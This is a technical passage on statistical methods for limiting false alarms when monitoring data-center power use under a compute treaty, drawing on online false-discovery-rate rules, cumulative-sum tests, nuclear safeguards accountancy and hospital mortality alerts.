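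Inspectors can use LORD on the example treaty by treating each year as one test. They raise an alarm if any of the year's 2,400 p-values is at most the year's level divided by 2,400. In this example, the limit on the false discovery rate, q, is 10%, the starting wealth is 5%, and the weights are the halving weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

1. As long as there are no alarms, the levels are those of the halving schedule: 2.5%, 1.25% and 0.63% in the first three years.
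2. Suppose the inspectors raise an alarm in year three. The first alarm earns the difference between q and the starting wealth, another 5%, and a new halving schedule starts for it. Year four gets 0.31% from the original schedule and 2.5% from the new one, a total of 2.8%. Detection of the 0.4-megawatt job is then 41% instead of 24%.
3. Without another alarm, year five gets 0.16% + 1.25%, or 1.4%.
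4. If year five does bring an alarm, it earns a full 10%. Year six gets 0.08% + 0.63% + 5%, or 5.7%.

Under LORD, the significance levels used so far add up to at most 10% before the second alarm, 20% before the third, and so on. Dividing their sum by the number of alarms gives a cautious estimate of the share of alarms that are false, much as in the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and LORD keeps this estimate at or below 10%. The proof that the real false discovery rate also stays within this limit assumes that the p-values are independent.

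SAFFRON, a later rule, is designed to avoid spending the error budget on tests of actual violations. It deducts from the budget only when a test's p-value exceeds a threshold such as 0.5, and then it deducts double. Innocent sites' p-values exceed 0.5 half of the time, so their tests still use the full amount on average, while tests of actual violations rarely use any. Tian and Ramdas use the same method in ADDIS-Spending, a rule that limits the chance of any false alarm. ADDIS-Spending also skips tests with very high p-values, which would be common if honest operators declared somewhat more power than they used.

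These refinements depend on earlier p-values, so correlated errors can make them unreliable. Jankovic, Fischer and Brannath (2025), in *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics*, show that when tests at two innocent sites are positively correlated, a low p-value in one makes a low p-value in the other more likely. Suppose two meters share a calibration error and their readings have a correlation of 0.5. If the first reads two standard deviations too high, the second has about a 6% chance of exceeding a 1% threshold. A rule that relaxes after low p-values would then relax just when false alarms are most likely. Plain alpha-spending doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't use earlier p-values.

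### Why the budget runs out

When a treaty works, inspectors hardly ever raise a correct alarm, so they regain almost none of their error budget. LORD then follows its starting schedule exactly, and in the example above, detection still falls to 7% by year ten. Researchers call this *alpha-death*. SAFFRON doesn't prevent it. Rebjock and colleagues found that SAFFRON improves slightly on LORD only when real anomalies make up a large share of the tests, typically more than half, while in most monitoring they make up less than 1%.

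Their remedy is to give older alarms less weight. Each new test multiplies the weight of every earlier alarm, true or false, by a factor δ below 1, and inspectors limit the false share of the weighted total. After a long period without alarms, this total is close to zero, and the rule can keep a minimum test level of qη(1 − δ), where η is a small constant that Rebjock and colleagues add to the number of alarms to avoid dividing by zero.

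They tested this on simulated streams of 20,000 observations, close to the treaty's 24,000 site-reports, with a limit of 10% and δ at 0.99. The share of anomalies ranged from 90% down to one in 10,000. As anomalies became rare, the ordinary rules stopped detecting them, while the versions with decaying memory still caught a substantial fraction. In exchange, a larger share of those versions' alarms over the whole stream was false. On real data from computer servers, where 4% of the time points were anomalous, the new versions kept much closer to the discounted limit than to the ordinary one.

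In the example treaty, with q at 10%, δ at 0.99 and η at 1, the minimum level would be 0.1% per check. Inspectors would catch the 0.4-megawatt job 82% of the time in any year, so a patient violator would gain nothing. But they would also raise at least 24 false alarms in ten years, as they would with a fixed α of 0.1%. The limit allows this because an alarm loses half its weight after 69 checks, or about ten days of reports. Rebjock and colleagues compared their rules with fixed thresholds and found a similar trade-off between missed anomalies and false alarms. They claim their rules have the advantage of letting users choose in advance the share of alarms that are false. For a treaty, that share would be a discounted average, which few diplomats would recognise as what they had asked for, so a fixed threshold seems easier to defend.

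Gang, Sun and Wang (2020), in *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control*, avoid alpha-death in another way, by estimating the probability that each flagged case is innocent and keeping the average of these probabilities over all alarms below the limit. With a limit of 10%, an alarm with a 2% chance of being false adds eight percentage points of room for later alarms, and one with a 25% chance uses up 15. A case with less than a 10% chance of innocence can always raise an alarm, however long the quiet period before it.

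This probability depends on how common violations are. If one report in 24,000 conceals a 0.4-megawatt job, a reading must be 5.1 standard deviations too high for the probability of innocence to fall below 10%, and inspectors catch 14% of such jobs. If violations are ten times as common, the threshold falls to 4.5 standard deviations and inspectors catch 31%. Gang and colleagues estimate the frequency from the data, but there is no such data under a treaty with no known violations, so the governments would have to negotiate how often to expect each other to cheat.

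### What e-values change

Newer methods replace p-values with e-values, scores that average at most one for an innocent site. The standard method, e-LOND, multiplies each period's share by one plus the number of earlier alarms, and its guarantee holds under any dependence. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, propose e-LORD, which spends a proportion of the remaining budget instead of following a fixed list of weights. An alarm never adds to the budget, because a false alarm among correlated tests may be followed by more. It does reduce how much of the budget later tests use, because the rule divides the amount deducted for each test by one plus the number of earlier alarms. e-LORD has better detection than e-LOND, but it needs e-values that remain valid given the earlier decisions.

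In simulations with 500 correlated tests and a limit of 5%, e-LORD found 70% of the real effects and e-LOND found 31%. However, 40% of the tests had real effects, which in the example treaty would mean 80 violators a month. Zhang and colleagues also analysed half-hourly counts of New York taxi passengers, looking for disruptions such as a snowstorm and the city's marathon. With a limit of 10%, e-LORD flagged 47 half-hours, four of them outside the known disruptions, and e-LOND flagged 33, two of them outside. In a separate comparison with a limit of 20%, the false share was 26% for an improved version of LORD and 36% for SAFFRON, which suggests that their assumption of independence fit these data poorly.

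Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with decaying memory on 10,000 and 20,000 observations. These detected more real effects than a comparable version of LORD when such effects were weak or rare. They don't solve the treaty's problem, however, because their formula doesn't discount the budget already used, so until the first alarm the levels must still add up to no more than the original budget.

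*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) improves e-LOND while keeping it valid under any dependence. The improved method also limits the expected value of the highest false share that the record ever reaches, a stricter guarantee that would appeal to governments worried about the treaty's worst moment. Part of the improvement is that a test that raised an alarm need not use up a place in the schedule. With a 5% limit and the halving weights, an alarm in year one that only just met its cutoff would raise year two's level from 2.5% to 5%. Before any alarm, the only gain comes from the e-values of past checks. For the 0.4-megawatt job, an honest site whose reading matches its declaration has an e-value of about 0.0003, so a treaty with no alarms would gain almost nothing.

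Using e-values also lowers the chance of detection. In year one of the halving schedule, a check needs an e-value of 96,000 to raise an alarm, which requires a reading 4.9 standard deviations above the declaration, compared with 4.3 for p-values. The chance of detecting the 0.4-megawatt job is 19%, compared with 40% for p-values. Since the false-alarm guarantee of alpha-spending with p-values also holds under any dependence between checks, e-values would give inspectors no advantage until the first alarm.

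### Whether an unconfirmed alarm should earn budget

LORD adds to the error budget after every alarm, including false ones. Its proof allows for this only if the tests are independent. If LORD treated every site check as a separate test, the faulty firmware update with its 160 false alarms would raise the permitted sum of levels to 16, so a meter manufacturer's error could lead to up to 16 more false alarms on average. Rebjock and colleagues mention a related problem called piggybacking, in which the budget from earlier alarms leads to a run of bad decisions.

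Adding to the error budget after unconfirmed alarms also creates bad incentives. An inspectorate that wanted more sensitive tests could get them by raising alarms. Here too, a state could loosen other states' thresholds by making harmless errors in its own declarations.

A safer rule would add to the error budget only for alarms that an investigation or the operator's own admission has confirmed. The inspectors would then use no more of the budget than LORD permits, so the limit on the false discovery rate should still hold, provided that confirming one alarm reveals nothing about measurement errors elsewhere. The additions would come late, since an investigation can take months, but delays are manageable. Rebjock and colleagues delay theirs by a fixed number of tests when neighbouring results are correlated.

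Even a confirmed violation raises the question of who should face the extra alarms. LORD, like the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, loosens the thresholds for every state when one cheats. The treaty could instead restrict the earned budget to checks on the state that cheated, so that inspectors would look harder there and the other parties would keep the thresholds they had agreed to.

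## Setting a limit in false alarms per year

Dividing a lifetime error budget into equal shares requires an end date. If a treaty has none, the parties can instead limit the rate of false alarms, for example to one every ten years.

Statisticians usually express such a limit as an *average run length*, the expected time until the first false alarm when nothing is wrong. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) defines the false-alarm rate as the reciprocal of the average run length. If inspectors compare each monthly reading with a fixed threshold and ignore earlier readings, and each comparison has probability α of a false alarm, the first false alarm comes in month i with probability α(1 − α)<sup>i−1</sup>. The average run length is then 1/α months, so an α of 1% gives an average of 100 months per site.

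For the 200 sites of the example treaty to produce one false alarm every ten years in total, each site needs an average run length of 200 × 120 = 24,000 months, or 2,000 years. The figure is this large because 200 sites accumulate 2,000 site-years in a decade.

### The cumulative-sum test

With a separate check each month, this limit requires an α of 1/24,000 and a threshold of 3.93 standard deviations. Such a check rarely detects a small job that runs continuously. A hidden load of 0.1 megawatts, enough to power roughly 100 H100-class chips, shifts every reading by one standard deviation. Each check then has a 0.17% chance of raising an alarm, so the first alarm takes about 50 years on average.

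In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test for factory quality control that adds up the evidence from successive readings. For a power meter, it works as follows:

1. Inspectors express the month's reading as x, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the declaration.
2. They choose the shift they most want to catch, μ standard deviations, and give the reading a score of μx − μ²/2. This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the earlier cost calculation. For a shift of one standard deviation, the score is x − 0.5.
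3. They add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, they set it back to zero.
4. They raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold b. After investigating, they start again from zero.

In symbols, W<sub>n</sub> = max(0, W<sub>n−1</sub> + μx<sub>n</sub> − μ²/2), starting from W<sub>0</sub> = 0. Five months at a site that declares 10 megawatts might look like this:

| Month | Reading (MW) | x | Score | Running total |
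|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.08 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 9.95 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.20 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10.15 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 10.12 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

None of these readings would raise an alarm at the original 0.233-megawatt threshold, but the last three together begin to look suspicious. Resetting negative totals to zero matters because scores at a complying site average −0.5. Without the reset, five years of compliance would leave a total of about −30, and an operator who then began to cheat could continue for five years before the total returned to zero.

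A threshold of b gives an average run length of at least e<sup>b</sup>. The proof uses the likelihood ratio for month n, L<sub>n</sub>, which averages one at a complying site, and a second running score, R<sub>n</sub> = (R<sub>n−1</sub> + 1)L<sub>n</sub>, which starts from zero. Each month adds one to this score and multiplies the result by a number that averages one, so after n months the score averages n. Likewise, the average score at the first alarm equals the average run length. But R<sub>n</sub> is also the sum, over every month in which a violation could have begun, of the likelihood ratio for all readings since that month. Page's total is the logarithm of the largest of these terms, so R<sub>n</sub> must be at least e<sup>b</sup> when the total reaches b and raises an alarm. The average run length is therefore at least e<sup>b</sup>.

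A run length of 24,000 months needs a threshold of ln 24,000, or about 10.1. Under a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the scores average +0.5 a month, so the total takes about 20 months to reach the threshold. If inspectors watched only one site and accepted one false alarm every ten years, the threshold would be ln 120, or about 4.8, and the delay would be about 10 months.

For long run lengths, no other test can do much better than Page's test. Halme and Koivunen (2026) review the theory behind this result in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*. The delay of any procedure is at least about ln(run length)/(μ²/2) when the run length is long, and Page's test attains this limit. In their simulation with a shift of half a standard deviation, the delay grew linearly with the logarithm of the run length, at the predicted slope.

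The 20-month delay is an average, with a standard deviation of about nine months, and is slightly higher than necessary. Because e<sup>b</sup> is only a lower bound on the run length, a threshold of 10.1 actually gives a run length of about 150,000 months. With thresholds tuned to the exact limits, the delays would be about 17 months for 200 sites and 6 months for one, still a difference of roughly ten months.

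### The price of extra sites

| | 1 site | 200 sites | 400 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run length needed per site (months) | 120 | 24,000 | 48,000 |
| Cumulative-sum threshold | 4.8 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Delay with the cumulative-sum test (months) | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| Threshold for separate monthly checks (standard deviations) | 2.39 | 3.93 | 4.10 |
| Delay with separate monthly checks (months) | 12 | about 600 | about 1,000 |

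(The delays are for a lasting shift of one standard deviation, with one false alarm every ten years over all sites.)

With one site, keeping a running total and checking each reading separately detect a violation about equally fast. With 200 sites, separate checks take 30 times as long as the running total. The running total grows steadily during a violation, while the chance that innocent errors push it to a given height falls exponentially with that height. Making false alarms 200 times rarer therefore adds only ln 200, or 5.3, to the threshold, and the total grows by that much in under eleven months of violation. A separate check uses only one reading, and readings that fall just short of its threshold don't affect later checks. Raising that threshold cuts the chance of an alarm during a violation from 8% a month to 0.17%.

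Halving the meter's error would turn the same 100-chip job into a shift of two standard deviations and cut the delay from 20 months to five.

The cumulative-sum test loses its advantage for large, sudden violations. A separate check at 3.93 standard deviations detects the 0.4-megawatt job from the earlier sections in about two months on average, while a cumulative-sum test designed for a shift of one standard deviation takes just over three. Inspectors could run two cumulative-sum tests with different values of μ and allot half of the permitted false alarms to each. This would raise both thresholds by ln 2 and delay detection of the 100-chip job by about six weeks.

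An operator can also exploit the choice of μ. If the test is designed for a shift of one standard deviation, a hidden job of half that size has an average score of zero, so the total drifts up and down and takes about ten years to reach the threshold. Running the 100-chip job only every other month would make it about as hard to detect. To catch such jobs sooner, inspectors would need another test with a smaller μ, which would still be slow because the delay grows with 1/μ².

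### When the error distribution is unknown

The calculations so far assume that meter errors follow a known normal distribution. Shin and colleagues removed this assumption by defining an *e-detector*, a non-negative running score whose average at any stopping time is at most the average time elapsed. The score R<sub>n</sub> above is one example. For any e-detector, setting the alarm at a score of 24,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 24,000 months.

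They tried the method on the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin was at most −1 before any improvement. With a run length of 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, the score crossed its threshold in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team. Treaty inspectors could similarly monitor a reporting tool if they knew the limits of its errors, even without knowing their distribution.

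A run length is also only an average, so a rule can meet it and still raise many false alarms early. Suppose a rule raises a false alarm in the first month half of the time and otherwise raises none for 48,000 months. Its average run length is about 24,000 months, but 200 sites would produce about 100 false alarms in the first month. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors cannot behave this way, because with a threshold of 24,000, the chance of a false alarm at a site within t months is at most t/24,000. The chance of any false alarm across all 200 sites in the first year is therefore at most 10%. A treaty that specifies a run length should probably include this stronger condition too.

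### Frequent balances at reprocessing plants

The same choices arose in nuclear safeguards in the 1980s at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel to recover plutonium. Under *near-real-time accountancy*, a plant calculates its material balance every few days, so a loss shows up sooner than it would in a single balance at the end of a long period.

Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, compared such tests on a model plant that processes ten tonnes of plutonium a year. The plant closes a balance every five working days, and the standard deviation of one balance is 4 kilograms. They noted that over an endless sequence of balances, the total false-alarm probability of most tests reaches one, so the expected time until a false alarm has to be used instead. But they also considered endless tests difficult because the parties want the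 inspectorate to state at regular intervals that nothing is missing. For technical reasons, they instead fixed the total false-alarm probability at 5% for a sequence of 60 balances.

Successive balances are not independent. The closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next, so an error in measuring it makes one balance too high and the other too low. Some of the tests therefore use *residuals*, the differences between each balance and the value that earlier balances predict. The table gives the chance of detecting a total loss of 50 kilograms by the last balance:

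| Test | Steady loss in balances 1–40 | Two bursts of six balances each | Every fifth balance, 11–46 | Almost even loss over all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of balances | 11.7% | 9.4% | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| Cumulative-sum test on balances | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Separate check of each residual | 39.0% | 99.6% | 62.0% | 4.9% |
| Cumulative-sum test on residuals | 99.8% | 99.9% | 94.5% | 5.3% |
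| Power-one test on residuals | 79.2% | 97.9% | 81.3% | 5.2% |

(The power-one test uses thresholds that widen over time, so that its total false-alarm probability can stay below one even in an endless sequence. The bursts are in balances 10–15 and 35–40.)

The cumulative-sum test on residuals is the best of these for every pattern except the last, where it is no better than chance. The test detects a change from the plant's earlier behaviour. If the loss begins with the first balance and never stops, it becomes part of the prediction and there is no change to find. For the same reason, the 99.8% for the steady loss in balances 1 to 40 is less impressive than it looks. The test typically detected that loss only at about the 50th balance, after the loss had stopped and all the plutonium was gone. A burst that began with the 20th balance raised an alarm by about the 23rd.

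A sixth test, the best one for an inspector who knows the pattern of the loss in advance, detects the even loss only 9.3% of the time. If the thief chooses the pattern hardest to detect, the inspector does best to ignore the intermediate balances and test the total once, at the end. Sensitivity and speed therefore conflict, and Avenhaus and colleagues found no test that was best in all cases. They recommended combining one test on the summed balances with one on residuals, using Bonferroni's rule to limit false alarms. They warned against running all the proposed tests at once, because the false-alarm rate could no longer be controlled.

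### Errors that persist

The low detection rates for an even loss come mostly from systematic error. If the plant never recalibrates its instruments, the standard deviation of the total over 60 balances is 154 kilograms. If it recalibrated them after every balance and systematic errors in measuring the stock were negligible, the figure would be 20.8 kilograms, and a test of the total would detect the 50-kilogram loss about 78% of the time.

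*On the effect of systematic errors in near real time accountancy* (1987) reports an even worse result for tests based on residuals. If analysts don't know the variance of the systematic error, and that variance is at least as large as the random error's, the average run lengths tend to infinity. If they know the variance, the test raises an alarm no sooner, on average, when there is a constant loss than when there is none. An inspectorate could therefore meet its limit on false alarms with a test that has no power against steady theft.

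The power meters in the example treaty have the same problem. Suppose half of the variance in the meters' errors comes from permanent offsets that differ from site to site. In a cumulative-sum test designed for a shift of one standard deviation, the total keeps climbing at any site whose meter reads more than 0.05 megawatts too high. About 48 of the 200 sites would have such a meter, and nearly all of them would eventually raise a false alarm, although the parties had agreed to only one per decade. Inspectors could estimate each offset from the site's first readings and subtract it, but they would then also subtract any hidden job that was already running. They would need an independent baseline, such as a test of the meter with a known load, and regular recalibration after that.

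Safeguards analysts later built these tests into software. *PROSA* (Beedgen and Sieking, 1987) describes a program that applies three tests to up to 30 balances, with the same false-alarm probability for each test. The program sets the thresholds by simulation because exact calculation is impractical beyond three balances. If each test has a 5% false-alarm probability, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm could be as high as 15%, so analysts who acted on any single alarm would have to lower the probability for each test.

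Beedgen (1988), in *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA*, tried an updated set of tests on real data from a one-week uranium run at the Barnwell plant in South Carolina in May 1981. Of four tests on 19 five-hour balances, only the power-one test raised an alarm, at the eighth balance. Beedgen then averaged the hourly stock readings and corrected measurement errors in one of the plant's columns. None of the three tests he reran, including the power-one test, raised an alarm, so the original alarm was probably a false one caused by the measurements.

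Page's test is still in use. Sandia National Laboratories' *Page’s trend test*, a guide to the laboratory's safeguards software, suggests reducing each standardised balance by half the size of the loss to be detected, which is equivalent to Page's score. It also notes that analysts may run two versions, one for abrupt losses and one for slow ones.

### Why the limits conflict

A limit on the rate of false alarms is incompatible with the limits on error probability in the earlier sections. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that any procedure with a finite average run length has a worst-case family-wise error rate and a worst-case false discovery rate of one. The worst case covers every pattern of violations and every rule for when to report the results.

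If the average time until the first alarm is finite when everyone complies, an alarm must come eventually, because any chance of waiting forever would make the average infinite. If the treaty body issues its report at that alarm, every site named in it is innocent, so both error rates are one, however long that average time is.

False alarms can accumulate even when a procedure limits the error rate at every date fixed in advance. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 data streams over 400 time steps, using Gandy and Lau's 2013 procedure to limit the false discovery rate to 5% at each fixed time. When no stream changed, the rate was about 5% at times 100, 200 and 400. But it was 91% if the user stopped at the first alarm, because the small chance of error at each step accumulated over hundreds of steps. A treaty body is likely to act when an alarm occurs, so the 91% would be the relevant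 figure.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe an alternative version of the test that gives up the finite run length. It keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a limit forever by giving less weight to violations that begin later. With one natural choice of weights, detecting a violation that begins in month 61 may require up to 8.2 more evidence on the logarithmic scale, or about 16 more months of data for a shift of one standard deviation. As with alpha-spending, a violator would benefit from waiting.

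### Error per month of monitoring

Their other solution lets the permitted error grow with time. *Error over patience* is the error rate at the time of the report divided by the expected monitoring time up to that report, again in the worst case. If this ratio is at most α, the error rate is at most αB for any reporting rule with an expected monitoring time of B or less. Parties that accept an error rate of q over an expected monitoring time of B therefore set α = q/B.

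Suppose the example treaty's parties accept a 10% chance of any false alarm in ten years. Then α is 0.10/120, or about 0.0008 per month. With 200 sites, inspectors flag a site when its score R<sub>n</sub> reaches 200/α = 240,000. The logarithm of this threshold is 12.4, so the 100-chip job takes about 25 months to detect.

The earlier limit of one false alarm per decade corresponds to a threshold of 24,000. Tightening the limit from an expected count of one to a 10% chance of any false alarm therefore adds less than five months of delay. The threshold is also the same in year ten and year fifty, so a violator gains nothing by waiting. But the guarantee weakens over time. The limit on the chance of a false alarm is 20% after twenty years and 100% after a century, when it no longer guarantees anything.

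Dandapanthula and Ramdas offer two versions. One uses the same threshold for every site and limits the expected number of false alarms in the report. The other follows the logic of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and limits the false discovery rate: if r sites have scores of at least 200/(αr), inspectors flag all of them. In their simulations of 100 streams over 400 steps, with q at 5% and shifts of half a standard deviation from step 101, the results were:

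| Rule | Chance of any alarm if nothing changes | Steps to identify 80% of 10 changed streams | Steps to identify 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold when several streams qualify | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| Same threshold for every stream | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| Separate tests, not adjusted for the number of streams | 97.0% | 61 | 68 |

Separate tests are faster but almost certain to raise a false alarm. The lower threshold saves 19 steps when ten streams change and 35 when fifty do. It would save no steps for a treaty with a single violator, because both rules require the same score for the first site.

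These guarantees cover only the sites flagged in one report, and Dandapanthula and Ramdas leave open how to count errors when monitoring continues through repeated changes. If inspectors clear an alarm, reset the site's score and carry on, the run length still limits the long-run rate of false alarms, but the 10% limit no longer covers the whole decade. The guarantees also allow errors at different sites to be correlated, but require each site's score to remain valid given all past readings from every site. A calibration error that several sites share for months breaks this condition, because a high reading at one site then predicts later high readings at the others.

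Inspectors can detect a violation sooner if they don't need to know where it is happening. Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared methods with a common run length of about 1,000 steps on 50 streams. When 25 streams shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, a test that added up all the running totals raised an alarm after eight steps on average, compared with 27 for their own method, which also identifies the changed streams. With five changed streams, the delays were 37 and 44 steps respectively. A pooled test could be useful against a state that spreads a hidden job thinly over many data centers, but the alarm would concern the state as a whole, and inspectors would still have to work out which sites to inspect.

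### Sites that open and close

All these calculations assume a fixed list of sites, but data centers open and close. Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, allow sensors to join and leave. They assume a known maximum number, K, of sensors active at once. The choice of active sensors may depend on past results but not on future readings, so inspectors could disconnect a site after flagging it. Readings may also depend on each other across sites and over time, as long as inspectors know how each reading should behave given the past.

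Their procedure has three steps:

1. For each active site and each possible starting month since the treaty began, inspectors multiply the likelihood ratios of all the site's readings from that month on, skipping months without readings.
2. They average these products over all the starting months. At a complying site, this average is an e-value.
3. They flag sites by Wang and Ramdas's e-value method with a limit of α, using K in place of the current number of sites.

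Lee and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is then at most α at every fixed time. The thresholds depend on K, not on the current number of sites, so a state can't loosen them by declaring unimportant sites as long as the total stays within the maximum. Leaving room for growth adds little delay. If the example treaty started with 200 sites and grew by 10% a year, it would have about 470 in its tenth year. Setting K at 470 from the beginning would delay detection of a shift of one standard deviation by less than two months.

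The averaging detects violations faster at new sites than at old ones. For a data center that opens in month 61, every starting month up to then gives the same product, the one for the site's whole record. With K at 470 and α at 10%, a 100-chip job that runs from opening day takes about 17 months to detect. If the same job begins in month 61 at a site that has been open since the start of the treaty, detection takes about 26 months, because only one starting month matches the beginning of the violation. This bias seems reasonable, since a new site has no record of compliance, but operators of older sites might try to take advantage of it.

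The guarantee applies to dates chosen in advance, not to the moment of the first alarm. In simulations by Dandapanthula and Ramdas with a 5% limit, the procedure's false discovery rate when nothing changed was 0.15% at step 400 but 5.9% for a report at the first alarm. In exchange, the procedure identified 80% of ten changed streams in 77 steps, eight fewer than the faster of their own two rules. It would suit the regular statements that Avenhaus and colleagues expected from a safeguards inspectorate, because their dates are fixed in advance. A limit per month of monitoring would be better for a treaty body that convenes whenever an alarm occurs.

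## Whether the assumed false-alarm rate is the real one

Every limit in the earlier sections assumes that the false-alarm probability (α) is known. For the example treaty's power meters, α comes from assuming that their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 megawatts. A real inspectorate would have to measure α. If α were ten times the assumed value, the treaty would produce about ten times as many false alarms as the parties had agreed to, whichever statistical limit they had chosen.

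### Demonstrating a rate

Agencies that buy radiation detectors for border crossings have to test similar claims. *False Alarm Testing for Radiation Detection Systems* (Leber and Pibida, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains how. The buyer first chooses a limit, such as one false alarm per 1,000 vehicles, and an acceptable risk of approving a detector that exceeds it, such as 5%. Testers assume that the detector exceeds the limit until the data show otherwise. They then count the alarms from n vehicles that carry no radioactive source.

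If each vehicle independently has a probability p of raising an alarm, the number of alarms follows a binomial distribution and the chance of none in n vehicles is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a detector exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000, this chance drops below 5% at 2,995 vehicles. If that many pass without an alarm, the buyer can be 95% confident that the real rate is below the limit. In general, setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

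Detectors that run continuously have no separate trials to count, so Leber and Pibida use a Poisson distribution, under which the chance of no alarms in t hours is e<sup>−λt</sup> for a rate of λ per hour. One American standard for personal detectors permits two false alarms in eight hours, and twelve hours without an alarm are enough to support that limit. By the same formula, inspectors would need thirty years without a false alarm to support a limit of one in ten years.

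The figure is the same for the example treaty if inspectors count reports. One expected false alarm in ten years requires an α of 1/24,000, and demonstrating that α is this low takes about 72,000 reports without a false alarm, or three treaty lifetimes. A year without a false alarm would show only that α is below about 1 in 800. Demonstrating that α meets Bonferroni's threshold of about two in a million would take 600 years.

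A test that permits no alarms also rejects most good equipment. Meters with a real α of exactly 1/24,000 would average three false alarms in 72,000 reports and pass only 5% of the time. Permitting some false alarms makes it easier for good meters to pass, but the test then takes even longer:

| False alarms permitted in the test | Vehicles needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Reports needed for a limit of 1 in 24,000 | Years of the example treaty | Chance of passing if the real rate is half the limit |
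|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 72,000 | 30 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 114,000 | 47 | 31% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 186,000 | 78 | 46% |
| 10 | 16,959 | 407,000 | 170 | 77% |

Inspectors can't confirm from experience the strict limits that governments would find most reassuring, but looser limits are much easier to verify. With α at 1%, inspectors expect 24 false alarms a year, and if they count exactly 24 in the first year, the real rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%.

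Inspectors could collect data faster by connecting a meter to a known load. If they read it every five minutes, they would have 72,000 readings in 250 days. But Leber and Pibida's calculation assumes independent trials, and all these readings share one meter's calibration error. Inspectors would learn a lot about that meter's random noise but very little about the other 199 meters.

Data from the treaty's own sites have a different weakness, because inspectors don't know which operators comply. They can count an alarm as false only after investigating it, and some investigations will end without a clear answer. People who test a radiation detector don't have this problem, because they know that the vehicles carry no source.

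### When the error model is wrong

Inspectors have to calculate a very small α because nobody can observe enough reports to measure it. They fit a model, such as a normal distribution, to ordinary readings and use it to predict how often extreme ones will occur. This prediction depends more on the model as the threshold gets stricter.

Suppose the meters' standard deviation is really 0.12 megawatts instead of 0.1. Alternatively, suppose that it is 0.1 for most readings, but that one reading in 1,000 comes from a temporary fault and has a standard deviation of 0.5 megawatts. The expected numbers of false alarms in ten years are then:

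| Threshold (MW) | Planned | Standard deviation of 0.12 MW | One faulty reading in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.233 | 240 | 630 | 247 |
| 0.393 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.460 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

With the higher standard deviation, false alarms are 2.6 times as frequent as planned at the loosest threshold and 30 times as frequent at the strictest. The cause is the shape of the normal distribution, whose tail shrinks roughly as e<sup>−z²/2</sup>. If the real standard deviation is k times the assumed one, the false-alarm rate at a threshold of z assumed standard deviations rises by a factor of about

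k × exp[(z²/2)(1 − 1/k²)].

The exponent grows with the square of the threshold. At a threshold of 0.460 megawatts, the parties would face a 78% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years, rather than the 5% chance they had agreed to.

Inspectors should notice a standard deviation of 0.12 fairly soon, because 200 readings from known loads are enough to estimate it to within about 10%. The occasional faults are harder to find because they raise the overall standard deviation by only 1%, and a batch of 200 readings has less than a one-in-five chance of including one. They hardly matter at the loosest threshold, but at the strictest they raise the number of false alarms from 0.05 to 4.3. Rare faults may therefore matter more than ordinary noise when the threshold is strict, even though nearly all the calibration data describe the noise.

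Nuclear safeguards also depend on estimated measurement errors. IAEA inspectors measure items that the operator has already measured, and the agency estimates the random and systematic errors from these paired measurements in past inspections. Burr (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, notes that the false-alarm and detection probabilities of material-balance tests depend on these estimates and on the assumed error model. The number of measurements in earlier inspections therefore affects how reliable the current inspection is.

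The false-alarm rate can be much higher than assumed when inspectors estimate the standard deviation from a small sample. Suppose the example treaty's inspectors use ten readings and treat the estimate as exact. Estimates that are too low add more false alarms than estimates that are too high prevent. On average, the threshold meant to give an α of 1% gives 2.1%, and the one meant to give 1/24,000 gives about 34 times that. Student's t-distribution corrects for this if the errors are normal, but it raises the stricter threshold from 3.9 to more than six estimated standard deviations. Inspectors would then miss all but very large hidden jobs.

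### England's hospital mortality alerts

Monitoring of English hospitals shows how far the number of alarms can differ from the nominal rate. Since 2007, Imperial College London has run a national alert system, separate from the regulator's system described earlier. It tracks deaths in 122 groups of patients, defined by diagnosis or procedure, at about 135 hospital trusts (Marang-van de Mheen, Abel and Shojania, 2018, *Mortality alerts, actions taken and declining mortality*). Each group has a cumulative-sum chart designed to detect mortality at least twice the national average.

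*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports that the designers set the threshold for a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each chart over 12 months. With 122 × 135 = 16,470 charts, that implies about 16 false alarms a year, or 158 between April 2007 and October 2016. The system generated 860 alerts in that period, more than five times as many. The expected number of false alarms may be lower than 158, because not every trust treats patients in every group.

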